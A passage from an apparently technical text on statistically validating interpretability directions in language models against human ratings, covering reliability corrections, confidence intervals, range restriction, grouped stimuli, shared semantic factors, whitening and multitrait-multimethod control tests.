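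The hard part is choosing the right reliability. In *Semantic Projection*, the preprint of the study above, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters and found a median agreement of 0.76. They then divided each correlation between projections and ratings by the corresponding agreement, without taking a square root, and reported an adjusted median of 0.61. (Dividing the median correlation, 0.47, by 0.76 gives 0.62, because the median of 52 ratios isn't exactly the ratio of the medians.) Using 0.76 as the reliability in Spearman's formula gives 0.47/√0.76 = 0.54.

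Neither number is quite the noise-free correlation. The 0.76 compares one person with an average of about 24 others, which contains little noise. Spearman's formula gives the correlation between one rater and a nearly noise-free average as about the square root of that rater's reliability, so a single rater's reliability is about 0.76² = 0.58. Dividing by 0.76 would be correct if Grand and colleagues had correlated the projections with one person's ratings, but they used the average of 25 people, which is far more reliable. Dividing by √0.76 assumes that the reliability of that average is 0.76, but it is higher.

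In the 2022 version, Grand and colleagues divided by the split-half reliability instead. Its median was 0.94, and the adjusted median fell to 0.52. They explain that split-half reliability is usually higher and so inflates the results less. They again divided by the reliability rather than its square root, which in Spearman's formula amounts to assuming that the projections are as noisy as the ratings.

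The reliability of 0.94 applies to an average over half the raters. For the average over all raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 2 × 0.94/(1 + 0.94) = 0.97. Correcting the correlation of 0.47 for the remaining unreliability in the ratings gives 0.47/√0.97 = 0.48.

| Divisor | Adjusted median | What the adjustment assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.61 | The projections were compared with one person's ratings |
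| √0.76 = 0.87 | 0.54 | The average of 25 raters has a reliability of only 0.76 |
| 0.94 | 0.52 | The average of half the raters was used, and the projections are equally noisy |
| √0.97 = 0.98 | 0.48 | The average of all 25 raters was used, and the projections have no noise |

With 25 raters per item, noise in the ratings explains almost none of the gap between 0.47 and 1. The 0.61 means that the projection predicts the group's average about 61% as well as a typical person does, not that the correlation would be 0.61 with perfect ratings.

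Adjusting for rater agreement is more misleading for pairwise order. In the preprint, a median of 65% of pairs ordered correctly became 90% after division by 73%, the rate at which raters agreed with each other. But random guessing gets 50% of pairs right, and the same division would raise that to 68%.

Noise matters more when norms come from fewer or less consistent raters. The split-half reliability of Warriner and colleagues' arousal norms was only 0.689. By the same steps, the full averages have a reliability of about 0.82, so even a perfect arousal direction would correlate with them at only √0.82 ≈ 0.90. The ceiling for valence is about 0.98. The test is meaningless when raters hardly agree. Grand and colleagues dropped four combinations, including clothing by size and cities by temperature, because a single rater's agreement with the rest was below 0.07.

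The assumption that a projection has no noise also needs some care. A given direction always gives the same projection for a word, but other reasonable anchor words would have produced a somewhat different direction. In the GloVe study, the cosine between one of the nine difference vectors and the average of the other eight was only 0.53, an angle of 57 degrees. Averaging all nine reduces this noise, and building the direction twice from separate anchors would show how much remains. Correcting the correlation for this noise estimates how well an ideal direction would do, but the noise still affects any result obtained with the actual direction. Researchers should therefore always report the uncorrected correlation, with the corrected one next to it.

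### A correlation over 45 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first principal component of their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66. Both correlations use only the 45 of their 171 emotions that had ratings in the human study.

To find out how precise such a correlation is, a statistician first transforms it with a formula due to Ronald Fisher:

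z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

The transformed value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the size of r. The interval for 0.81 takes four steps:

1. z = ½ ln(1.81/0.19) = 1.127.
2. The standard error is 1/√42 = 0.154.
3. The 95% interval for z is 1.127 ± 1.96 × 0.154, or 0.825 to 1.429.
4. Reversing the transformation with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives 0.68 to 0.89.

For the arousal correlation of 0.66, the same steps give z = 0.793 and an interval of 0.45 to 0.80. Both correlations are clearly above zero, but the valence component could account for 46% to 79% of the variance in the ratings, and the arousal component for 20% to 64%. If another model had a valence correlation of 0.75 on the same emotions, that would be no reason to think it represents valence less well.

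These intervals cover the uncertainty from which emotions happened to be on both lists, but not from the choice of layer and component. For arousal there was more than one component to choose from, since the researchers note that the arousal factor occupied a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. Choosing the better of two unrelated components, with either sign allowed, would produce an average correlation of about 0.17 over 45 emotions. So selection can't explain the correlation of 0.66, though it may have increased it a little.

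The correlations also test something different from the projection of new stimuli. Each of the 45 points is an emotion vector averaged over some 1,200 stories, and the component is the main axis along which such vectors differ. A high correlation shows that the vectors are arranged roughly as people arrange the emotions. Averaging removes nearly all the noise in a single text, so the correlation doesn't show how well the axis would score one new sentence.

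Suppose that a story's projection equals its emotion's valence plus noise, and that the noise has nine times the variance of valence. The projections of single stories then correlate with valence at 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32. If the noise is independent across stories, averages over 1,200 stories for each emotion correlate with valence at 1/√(1 + 9/1,200) = 0.996. A monitor that reads one message at a time would have to work with the lower correlation, even though the axis is the same.

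Sofroniew and colleagues call the result a "sanity check". They expect that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words, might show a similar structure. That seems right, and it limits the conclusion further, since we can't tell from the arrangement of the vectors whether it reflects a large model's understanding of emotion or ordinary word associations.

### A correlation over 44,728 words

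Sun and colleagues report correlations of 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal across 44,728 words, and they describe both as significant, with p below 10⁻¹⁶.

A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this large if the true correlation were zero. The test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²)

For arousal, t is 0.23 × 211.5/0.973, or about 50. Values beyond 2 have p below 0.05, and for 50 the true p is smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. But r² is 0.053, so the projections account for only about 5% of the variance in the arousal ratings. The p-value is so small because t grows with the square root of the number of words, even if r² stays the same. With this many words, a correlation of 0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance, would also have p below 10⁻¹⁶.

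The confidence interval is more useful here than the p-value. Fisher's method puts it at 0.22 to 0.24, so the correlation is certainly weak but not zero. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the weakness, because the lexicon's arousal scores have a split-half correlation of 0.98. It is still unclear why an axis that fitted 27 labels so well does so poorly on words.

Sun and colleagues argue that arousal depends on the situation, which an isolated word doesn't supply, whereas valence is a more stable part of a word's meaning. They cite several earlier studies that found the same asymmetry. But the people who rated the lexicon also saw words without context, and they agreed closely about arousal, so the information must be available from the word, at least to a person who can imagine a typical situation for it. A weaker form of the explanation could still hold, in which the model may not compute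 a word's typical arousal when it gets only the word.

The other explanation is overfitting. Sun and colleagues measured the fit of their regression on the same 27 labels they used to fit it, and they don't report predictions for held-out labels. An ordinary regression with 10 components would reach a correlation of about 0.62 with 27 random ratings, and one with 20 components would reach about 0.88. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which lowers these correlations but doesn't bring them to zero.

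Overfitting is a bigger concern for arousal than for valence. The first component alone fitted valence well, and a single component has little room to overfit. Much of the fit for arousal came from combining components, since no single one fitted it well.

The 27 labels also cover the arousal scale poorly. In the model's ratings, which Sun and colleagues used for the fit, 22 of the labels lie between 0.35 and 0.93 on a scale from −1 to 1. Only disappointment and sadness are below zero, and relief, remorse and grief are the next lowest. The calm end of the axis depends on these five emotions, four of them unpleasant. An axis fitted to these labels may partly separate sorrow from everything else. If so, there is no particular reason to expect low scores for words like "grain" and "dull", which people place at the bottom of the arousal scale.

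Both explanations are probably partly true, but overfitting and the shortage of calm labels seem to account for more of the problem with arousal. Two easy tests would help. The researcher could refit the axis 27 times, leaving out one label each time, and correlate the predictions for the omitted labels with their ratings. She could also project whole sentences that people have rated for arousal. If missing context is the main cause, the correlation for sentences should be well above 0.23.

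Sun and colleagues don't report how the valence projections correlate with the arousal ratings, or the arousal projections with the valence ratings. People's ratings of the two attributes are related, so a correlation as low as 0.23 could come from an axis that mostly follows valence. This is possible even though the two axes are perpendicular. If activations spread mainly along the diagonal between the axes, a point that is high on one is usually high on the other, and the two sets of projections correlate strongly.

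### How the spread of the stimuli changes r

In the invented table of eight words, every projection is off by exactly one point and r is 0.90. If the researcher tests only the four middle words, c to f, each projection is still off by one point, but r falls to 0.60 because the differences between the words are smaller. Statisticians call this range restriction. Testing only the four outer words, a, b, g and h, raises r to 0.95.

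For larger samples there is a formula. If a set of stimuli gives a correlation r, and a second set has u times the standard deviation in its ratings, then the second set should give

r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

as long as the relation is a straight line and the projections scatter around it equally everywhere. A direction that reaches 0.71 on one set would reach 0.45 on words with half the spread and 0.83 on words with one and a half times the spread. So a study that tests only very pleasant and very unpleasant words, like the list of 399 words that Wolfe and Caliskan used for GPT-2, will tend to report higher correlations than a study that samples a whole lexicon.

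Range restriction may contribute to Sun and colleagues' low arousal correlation but can't fully explain it. By the formula, restriction would reduce a correlation of 0.71 to 0.23 only if the arousal ratings had less than a quarter of the spread of the valence ratings, which is implausible for a lexicon of this size.

Grand and colleagues tested whether their results depended on a few extreme items. The projections might order "whale" and "mouse" correctly by size but fail on the animals in between. For each of the 32 combinations with significant results, they removed the items with the most extreme ratings, two at a time, until they had removed ten. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. This is fairly reassuring, because the correlation would have fallen close to zero if the projections worked only for extreme items.

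Their explanation of the drop is less convincing. The split-half reliability of the ratings also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, and a regression found no significant difference between the two declines (p = 0.14), so they conclude that extreme items help only to the extent that they make the human ratings more certain. But by Spearman's formula, that loss of reliability would lower a correlation of 0.61 only to about 0.60. Most of the drop is what one would expect from a narrower range, so it is weak evidence about noise.

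Researchers should report a correlation with the standard deviation of the ratings used to compute it, because correlations from two sets of stimuli are comparable only if the ratings have similar spreads. A random sample of stimuli from published norms is a good default, because other researchers can draw a similar one. If the direction will be used to make fine distinctions, such as between mildly and moderately dangerous requests, researchers should also report the correlation within that narrow range.

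### Correlations carried by groups

The four outer words from the table illustrate a second problem. Their ratings are 1, 2, 7 and 8, and their projections are 2, 1, 8 and 7. The direction gets the order wrong within both pairs, so the correlation within each pair is −1. The overall correlation is still 0.95 because the gap between the pairs is much larger than the differences within them. Spearman's ρ is lower, at 0.60, because ranks ignore the size of the gap.

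The highest correlation in the GloVe study, 0.94 for first names by gender, has this structure. To increase the variation in gender, Grand and colleagues chose the 20 most common male names, the 20 most common female names and 10 unisex names. These 50 names form 1,225 pairs, and in 800 of them the two names come from different groups. A direction that always ordered the groups correctly but ordered names at random within each group would get about 800 + 212 pairs right, or 83%, compared with the actual 87%. This calculation assumes that people's ratings never mixed the groups, which is an oversimplification for the unisex names. But it shows that knowing which group a name belongs to is enough for most of the score. The result therefore supports the claim that the direction separates male from female names, but it is weak evidence that the direction grades names within a group.

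A correlation splits into the two parts exactly:

r = √(Bx·By) · r(between) + √((1 − Bx)(1 − By)) · r(within)

Here Bx and By are the shares of the variance in each variable that lie between groups. r(between) is the correlation of the group means, weighted by group size, and r(within) is the correlation after subtracting each group's mean from its members. If 80% of the variance in both variables lies between groups and the group means correlate at 0.9, the total correlation is 0.72 even when r(within) is zero.

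Sofroniew and colleagues' study of preferences shows why this matters for interpretability. They had Claude choose between pairs of 64 activities and computed an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating that chess players have. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity's description correlated with its Elo score at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. But the activities came in eight categories, with names such as Helpful, Social, Aversive and Unsafe. When Hong repeated the test on Llama, the "content" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.70, and the category averages were far apart:

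| Category | Mean Elo score in Llama |
|---|---|
| Self-curiosity | 1,310 |
| Helpful | 1,292 |
| Social | 1,211 |
| Engaging | 1,151 |
| Neutral | 983 |
| Unsafe | 726 |
| Aversive | 707 |
| Misaligned | 621 |

Four categories are near the top, three are near the bottom, and only one is in between. A vector that only separated agreeable activities from nasty ones could produce a correlation of 0.7 without predicting which of two helpful activities the model prefers. To test for this, a researcher can subtract each category's mean from the activations and from the Elo scores, then correlate what is left. The same check is useful for any designed list of stimuli, because such lists usually contain a pleasant block and an unpleasant block.

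### Stimuli that are not independent draws

Intervals and p-values assume that every stimulus is a separate random draw from the material the researcher wants to make a claim about. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) showed how often this assumption fails. Experimenters of the time tested whether their results would hold for new participants, but treated their list of words as if it were the whole language. A result could therefore be highly significant and still depend on the twenty or so words the experimenter happened to choose. Clark proposed treating words, like participants, as a random sample and including the variation between them in the test.

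With directions, the problem usually comes from templates. Suppose a researcher writes ten sentence templates, fills each in twenty ways, and finds r = 0.40 over the 200 sentences. Fisher's interval for 200 independent stimuli is 0.28 to 0.51. But sentences from one template resemble each other, both in how people rate them and in where they project. A rough formula for the effective number of stimuli is

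n(effective) = n/(1 + (m − 1) · Bx · By)

where m is the number of sentences per template and Bx and By are again the shares of variance between groups. If both shares are 0.7, the 200 sentences are worth about 19 independent ones. The interval for r = 0.40 then runs from −0.07 to 0.72, so the researcher can't even exclude a true correlation of zero.

One simple remedy is to average the ratings and the projections within each template and correlate the ten pairs of averages, although this measures only the correlation between templates. Another is a cluster bootstrap, in which the researcher draws ten templates at random with replacement, keeps all the sentences from each, computes r, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is an interval that accounts for the resemblance between sentences from the same template. The interval is still rough with only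 ten templates, and writing new templates helps more than adding sentences to the existing ones.

Word lists have a milder version of the problem, because they contain families such as "happy", "happily" and "happiness". This hardly matters for Sun and colleagues' lexicon. Even if its 44,728 words carried only as much information as 5,000 independent words, the interval for arousal would widen to 0.20–0.26.

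The 52 combinations in the GloVe study also overlap, since they share nine categories and 17 attributes. Poor vectors for cities, for example, would weaken the results for every combination that includes cities. Grand and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.55 for the median correlation, but this is probably somewhat too narrow for new categories and attributes. They did account for the overlap in their analysis of extreme items, using a mixed-effects regression with a separate baseline and slope for each category and each attribute. Such models are now the standard answer to Clark's objection.

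## Why a high correlation can come from another attribute

A correlation can be precise, come from independent stimuli and hold within every group, and still reflect a different attribute from the one the direction is named after. Words that people rate as kind also tend to be pleasant, soft and beautiful, so a direction that tracks any of these attributes will correlate with ratings of kindness.

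### Human scales overlap

Osgood found the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity using the semantic differential, a method that *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) describes in full. These three dimensions can summarize dozens of rating scales because ratings on different scales are strongly correlated.

Andrei Boutyline and Ethan Johnston recently repeated a 1958 semantic differential study by having 1,750 Americans rate 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and kind–cruel, with about 24 people rating each word on each scale. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found that three principal components accounted for more than half of the variance across 32 of these scales. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) lists the words at the ends of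 each component. The first runs from "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace", the second from "lazy" and "soft" to "sword" and "army", and the third from "chair" and "box" to "tornado" and "puppies".

### The product rule for a shared factor

Suppose a direction is supposed to represent kindness but follows only a general factor G, which for words is roughly good versus bad. Let d be the projections and T the human ratings of kindness, with d, G and T all rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Both d and T can then be split into a part that follows G and a remainder that is uncorrelated with G:

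d = r(d,G) · G + u

T = r(G,T) · G + v

The correlation between d and T is the average of their product over all the words. The terms that multiply G by u or v average to zero, which leaves

r(d,T) = r(d,G) · r(G,T) + average of u · v

The last term measures what the direction shares with kindness beyond general goodness. If it is zero, the direction's correlation with kindness ratings is r(d,G) × r(G,T). With invented values of 0.80 for r(d,G) and 0.85 for r(G,T), a direction with no information specific to kindness still correlates with kindness ratings at 0.68.

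The same direction would do about as well on other scales that depend on G:

| Scale | Correlation of the scale with G | Correlation of the scale with the direction |
|---|---|---|
| kind–cruel | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| beautiful–ugly | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| healthy–sick | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| fast–slow | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A researcher looking for beauty could have called this direction a beauty direction on nearly the same evidence. If she had then checked it only against fast–slow, she would have wrongly concluded that it was selective for beauty.

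With these values of r(d,G) and r(G,T), the average of u · v can lie anywhere between −0.32 and 0.32. A direction with a lot of specific information about kindness could therefore reach almost 1. A correlation well above 0.68 would be evidence of such information, but to know that 0.68 is the relevant threshold, the researcher has to measure how strongly G correlates with the projections and with the ratings. (Partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of G from both, makes this comparison in a single number.)

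Word ratings share more than one factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, each adds to the correlation between a direction and a scale by the product of its own correlations with the two. Since three components account for more than half of the variance in the survey, a direction that combined them in the best proportions for a typical scale would correlate with it at √0.5 = 0.71 or more, even with no information about what distinguishes that scale from the others. Many published correlations between projections and ratings are no higher than this.

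### Twenty-eight scales in one model

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether language models have the same overlaps as people. They used the embedding matrix, where the model looks up a fixed vector for each token before the first layer, so they did not have to choose a context or a layer. They kept the 301 of the 360 survey words that are single tokens and used 28 of the scales. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, normalized each pair's difference to unit length and averaged the ten results. A word's score was the cosine between its vector and this average direction.

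The correlations between scores and human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and were moderately weaker in Llama and Qwen models. The 1958 researchers had picked the words for their high variance on other psychological scales, so a random sample of words would probably give somewhat lower correlations.

The 28 sets of scores were also correlated with one another. Three principal components held 40 to 55% of their variance, compared with the 11% expected if the sets had been unrelated and equally variable. The first component was clearly good–bad in all three models. The second resembled vividness more than potency, with blank–colorful and bland–savory contributing most, and the third roughly matched activity.

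The researchers then compared how the scales overlap in the 12-billion-parameter model with how they overlap in the survey. For every pair of scales, they calculated the correlation between the human ratings and the correlation between the model scores. Across pairs, these two measures correlated at 0.82. When they replaced the correlation between model scores with the cosine between the two scales' directions, the result was 0.76. Many of the cosines were below 0.05, but a large share were between 0.1 and 0.3.

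This is good evidence that the model's scales overlap in much the same way as people's do, but much weaker evidence that the kind–cruel direction represents kindness in particular. Directions that captured only the three shared factors would produce a similar pattern. Correlating each direction's scores with the human ratings on the other 27 scales would be an obvious check, but the study does not report these correlations.

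Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the overlaps affect the model's answers by shifting words along the directions. For example, they might shift "winter" towards "beautiful" and ask the model whether it associated the word more with "kind" or "cruel". Each shift was 35% of the length of the word's vector, and they then restored the vector to its original length. They averaged the answers over ten antonym pairs and both orders of the two adjectives.

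The effect on the other scale grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, moving along one direction in the most closely aligned pairs shifted the other scale by about 10 percentage points. Geometry predicts this proportionality, since moving a vector a distance s along one direction changes its projection on another by s times the cosine between them. The experiment shows that the model's answers follow the same relationship, so a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to "kind" partly represents kindness in the model.

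These results come from vectors that the model has not yet processed, but most claims about directions concern the middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the study on activations from layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one. They put each of the 360 words into short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the activations. Correlations with the ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8 across 32 scales, and three components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the projections.

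Effects on other scales were again proportional to the cosines. They were much smaller in the large model, but so were the effects on the target scale. The researchers therefore think that the large model resists steering in general, and that its attributes aren't any more independent.

### The dispute over whitening

If the overlap is unwanted, a researcher can remove much of it by whitening, a linear transformation that makes the vectors' coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance.

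In an invented space with two uncorrelated coordinates, the first follows general pleasantness and has a standard deviation of 3 across all words, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The kind–cruel difference is (3, 1) and the beautiful–ugly difference is (3, −1), so their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80, and the scores of words on the two directions correlate at 0.98. Whitening, which here means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, changes the differences to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both the cosine and the correlation between the scores drop to zero.

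In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call two concepts causally separable if each can change while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They argue that separable concepts should have perpendicular directions, and that the ordinary inner product doesn't reliably show this.

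Their argument starts from how a model picks its next token. It takes the inner product of its final activation λ with a vector γ for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding, and turns these products into probabilities. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by the inverse transpose of A times λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the angles between the γ vectors. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it doesn't favour one set of angles over another. Park and colleagues therefore chose the inner product

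⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ · Cov(γ)⁻¹ · γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. Using it is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings first. They justify the choice with the assumption that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing one concept says little about a separable one.

Researchers tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, building each direction from pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular under the inner product they used. Adding a male–female steering vector derived from this inner product made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king". *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) makes a related case for image models.

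Kozlowski and colleagues accepted that whitening reduces off-target effects but suspected it also distorts the concepts. When they whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They concluded that people draw on the shared variance when they judge words, so the overlap is part of the meaning and a faithful representation should keep it.

The drop is weaker support for this than it seems. By the product rule, a direction's correlation with a general factor raises its correlation with ratings, even if the direction contains nothing specific to the scale. Removing the factor should therefore lower the correlation whether or not the overlap is part of the scale's meaning. Whitening also magnifies the dimensions along which the vectors vary least. Ten antonym pairs probably give noisy estimates along those dimensions, so part of the drop may be noise.

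Perpendicular directions are weak evidence that two attributes are separate, because they are too easy to get. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique published online, applied the whitening procedure from a follow-up paper by Park's group to emotion words. Words for joy scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although opposites would be expected to score negative. Five categories of random objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", produced the same pattern, and so did unembeddings from an untrained model.

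In a space of n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero under this inner product as a sign of separability, and systematic departures from zero as a sign of association. The departures are informative, but unrelated noise would also give a value near zero.

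The theory also covers less than the phrase "linear representation" suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory applies only to the last layer, whereas researchers usually take directions from middle layers. Most of the 27 concepts are grammatical forms or languages. A few, such as small–big and male–female, resemble scales from the semantic differential, but none is like kind–cruel. Kind–cruel and good–bad may not be separable, because there may be no word that means the same as "cruel" except that it's good.

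### What each view implies for a test

If the overlap is part of the meaning, a kindness direction should correlate with beauty ratings, but only through kindness. In the invented table above, if kindness and beauty ratings have only G in common, they correlate at 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. A direction that correlates with kindness at 0.68, and with beauty only through kindness, should then correlate with beauty at 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. The direction in the table correlates with beauty at 0.64, so it fails even when the overlap is counted as part of the meaning.

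Under the stricter separability view, changing beauty while kindness stays fixed should not move the projection at all. This view still allows a correlation on ordinary words. Park and colleagues note that separable concepts may well be correlated in natural text, and the same can be true of any list of test words. Testing for separability therefore requires matched stimuli, such as descriptions of kind and cruel people in which half of each group is beautiful and half is ugly.

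The two views differ most on such stimuli. Suppose a kind person's projection falls when he is described as ugly. On the first view this is acceptable if readers also rate him as less kind, and on the second it is an error. The intended use seems a better guide than the geometry for choosing between the views. A direction meant to predict human judgements should reproduce people's biases, but a monitor meant to detect cruelty should not miss it because the prose is beautiful.

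Measuring the angle between two directions can't replace either test. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that projections onto perpendicular directions can still be statistically dependent, so the researcher has to examine the projections themselves.

### Frequency, length, topic and other confounds

A direction can also agree with ratings of the wrong attribute through a confound, even without shared meaning. A confound C contributes r(d,C) · r(C,T) to the correlation between the direction d and the ratings T, so it matters only if it correlates with both in the test. Its contribution can't be larger than its own correlation with the ratings. If word frequency correlates with valence ratings at 0.2, a direction that followed only frequency could reach a correlation of 0.2 with valence but not 0.7. Weak correlations are much more vulnerable to confounds. A confound that correlates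 with arousal ratings at 0.25 could by itself produce the 0.23 that Sun and colleagues found for their arousal axis.

A direction for pleasantness can easily pick up word frequency as well, because pleasant words are on average more common than unpleasant ones. One of the 27 directions that Park and colleagues built ran from common words to rarer synonyms, such as "bad" to "terrible". In LLaMA-2, under the ordinary inner product, this direction overlapped considerably with those for many concepts unrelated to frequency. Whitening reduced these overlaps a lot, which is a reason to try it even for someone who wants to keep overlaps in meaning.

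The length of a text affects its activation whether the researcher takes the last token or averages over tokens. The last token of a long text follows more context than the last token of a short one, and the model may represent position as well as content. Averages over longer texts are less noisy, so they tend to lie closer to the overall mean.

The number of tokens matters most for single words. The LLaMA-2 tokenizer splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the activation at the last position starts out as the one for "cess". If a tokenizer splits "unkind" into "un" and "kind", an early-layer direction may give it nearly the same score as "kind". Keeping only single-token words, as Kozlowski and colleagues did, avoids this problem but leaves mostly common words.

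Concreteness usually becomes a confound through the choice of examples. A danger direction built from "knife" and "explosion" at one end and "idea" and "permission" at the other also runs from concrete to abstract, so it would score "hammer" above "blackmail". The ratings can contain the same confound. In the survey, "chair" and "box" were at the still end of the activity component, so a direction that tracked only concreteness might partly correlate with activity ratings.

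The activation norm, which is the length of the vector, affects the score because a projection equals the length times the cosine. In the earlier three-number example, "holiday" was displaced from the mean by (2, 1, 0) and scored 2. A word displaced by (4, 2, 0) points in the same direction but scores 4. If activations are longer for some kinds of word, such as rare ones, those words get more extreme scores at both ends of the scale. Using cosines removes this effect but also discards any real information about intensity that the length contains.

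Topic is probably the most serious of these confounds, because it can correlate strongly with the ratings. Texts about weddings are mostly pleasant and texts about hospitals mostly unpleasant, so a direction that separated the two topics would do well on many valence tests. This problem affects probes as much as differences of means. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could also learn to use maleness.

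Their remedy is to build directions from pairs that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". But it is hard to be sure that a pair differs in just one way, since "king" and "queen" are also different playing cards. Building a valence direction this way is even harder, because few pairs of texts differ only in pleasantness.

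## Control attributes and the test of selectivity

A direction named after valence should agree with valence ratings better than with ratings of dominance, arousal or any other attribute. The degree to which it does so is its selectivity. To measure selectivity, a researcher finds ratings of other attributes, called control attributes, for the same stimuli and correlates the projections with those ratings too. The calculation takes minutes, but it is harder to choose good controls and work out what their correlations should be, because the expected correlation is usually not zero.

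### Choosing the controls

The most informative control is the attribute that people could most easily mistake for the target. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, give an example from personality testing. Social poise is probably easy to tell apart from aesthetic interests, but a test of it should also differ from a test of leadership. For a valence direction, dominance is a useful control because pleasant words such as "victory" often suggest power as well. Useful controls for a danger direction include plain unpleasantness and arousal. For a direction meant to represent truth, one is how familiar a statement sounds.

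A researcher can look for rival attributes by correlating the target ratings with every other set of norms that covers her stimuli, then examining the attributes with the highest correlations first. She should also read the stimuli with the most extreme projections and look for other things they have in common, since the rival may be an attribute that nobody has rated.

No list of control attributes is ever complete. Campbell and Fiske compare the problem to proving that some object does not exist. A researcher can show that her measure overlaps little with measures of B and C, but "no dependable generalization beyond B and C can be made". A careful researcher therefore names the controls in her claim, as in "follows valence more closely than dominance, arousal or concreteness". Campbell and Fiske also recommend including at least two attributes that ought to be independent of each other.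 Concreteness is too easy a test to be the only control for valence, but it is a useful addition because a substantial correlation between it and a valence direction suggests that something like word frequency or a poor choice of examples may be affecting all the scores.

The control ratings also have to be about as reliable and as widely spread as the target ratings. Suppose a direction follows two attributes equally and would correlate with each at 0.60 if the ratings had no noise. If the target ratings have a reliability of 0.95 and the control ratings only 0.50, the observed correlations are 0.58 and 0.42, and the direction looks selective when it isn't. A narrow range on the control attribute has the same effect. If the stimuli have only half the usual spread on that attribute, the correlation of 0.60 drops to 0.35. Campbell and Fiske considered unequal ranges across attributes worse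 than a narrow range on all of them. A researcher should therefore report the reliability and spread of the ratings for the target and every control.

Norms such as the Glasgow set, in which the same people rated each word on nine scales, make the ratings easy to compare. But a rater's general impression of a word can affect all of their ratings of it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske cite E. L. Thorndike, who found in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, which he judged too high to be real. Warriner and colleagues reduced this effect by having each person rate only one attribute.

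### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske argued that every score reflects both the intended trait and the method of measuring it. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and the children also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The classmates were probably rating largely how much they liked each child, so their ratings alone are weak evidence that courteous children are honest.

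To separate traits from methods, a researcher measures several traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. With directions, the two methods are projection and human rating. Here are invented results for three directions and 300 words:

| | Valence ratings | Dominance ratings | Concreteness ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence direction | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Dominance direction | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
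| Concreteness direction | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

The full matrix also includes the correlations within each method:

| Pair of attributes | Between the ratings | Between the projections |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and dominance | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Valence and concreteness | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Dominance and concreteness | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Campbell and Fiske read such a matrix by four rules:

1. Two measures of the same attribute should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
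2. That correlation should be higher than any other in its row or column of the table that compares the methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method.
4. The attributes should correlate with one another in the same pattern everywhere in the matrix.

All three directions correlate well enough with the ratings they are named after. For valence and concreteness, that correlation is also the highest in its row and column. For dominance it is not, because the dominance direction correlates slightly better with valence ratings (0.60) than with dominance ratings (0.58).

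Campbell and Fiske thought the row-and-column rule almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests often broke it. In a well-known case, three subtests of the George Washington Social Intelligence Test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.40, even when the tasks were of different kinds. Social intelligence didn't appear distinct from general intelligence, although agreement between several measures of it had seemed to support the idea of a separate ability.

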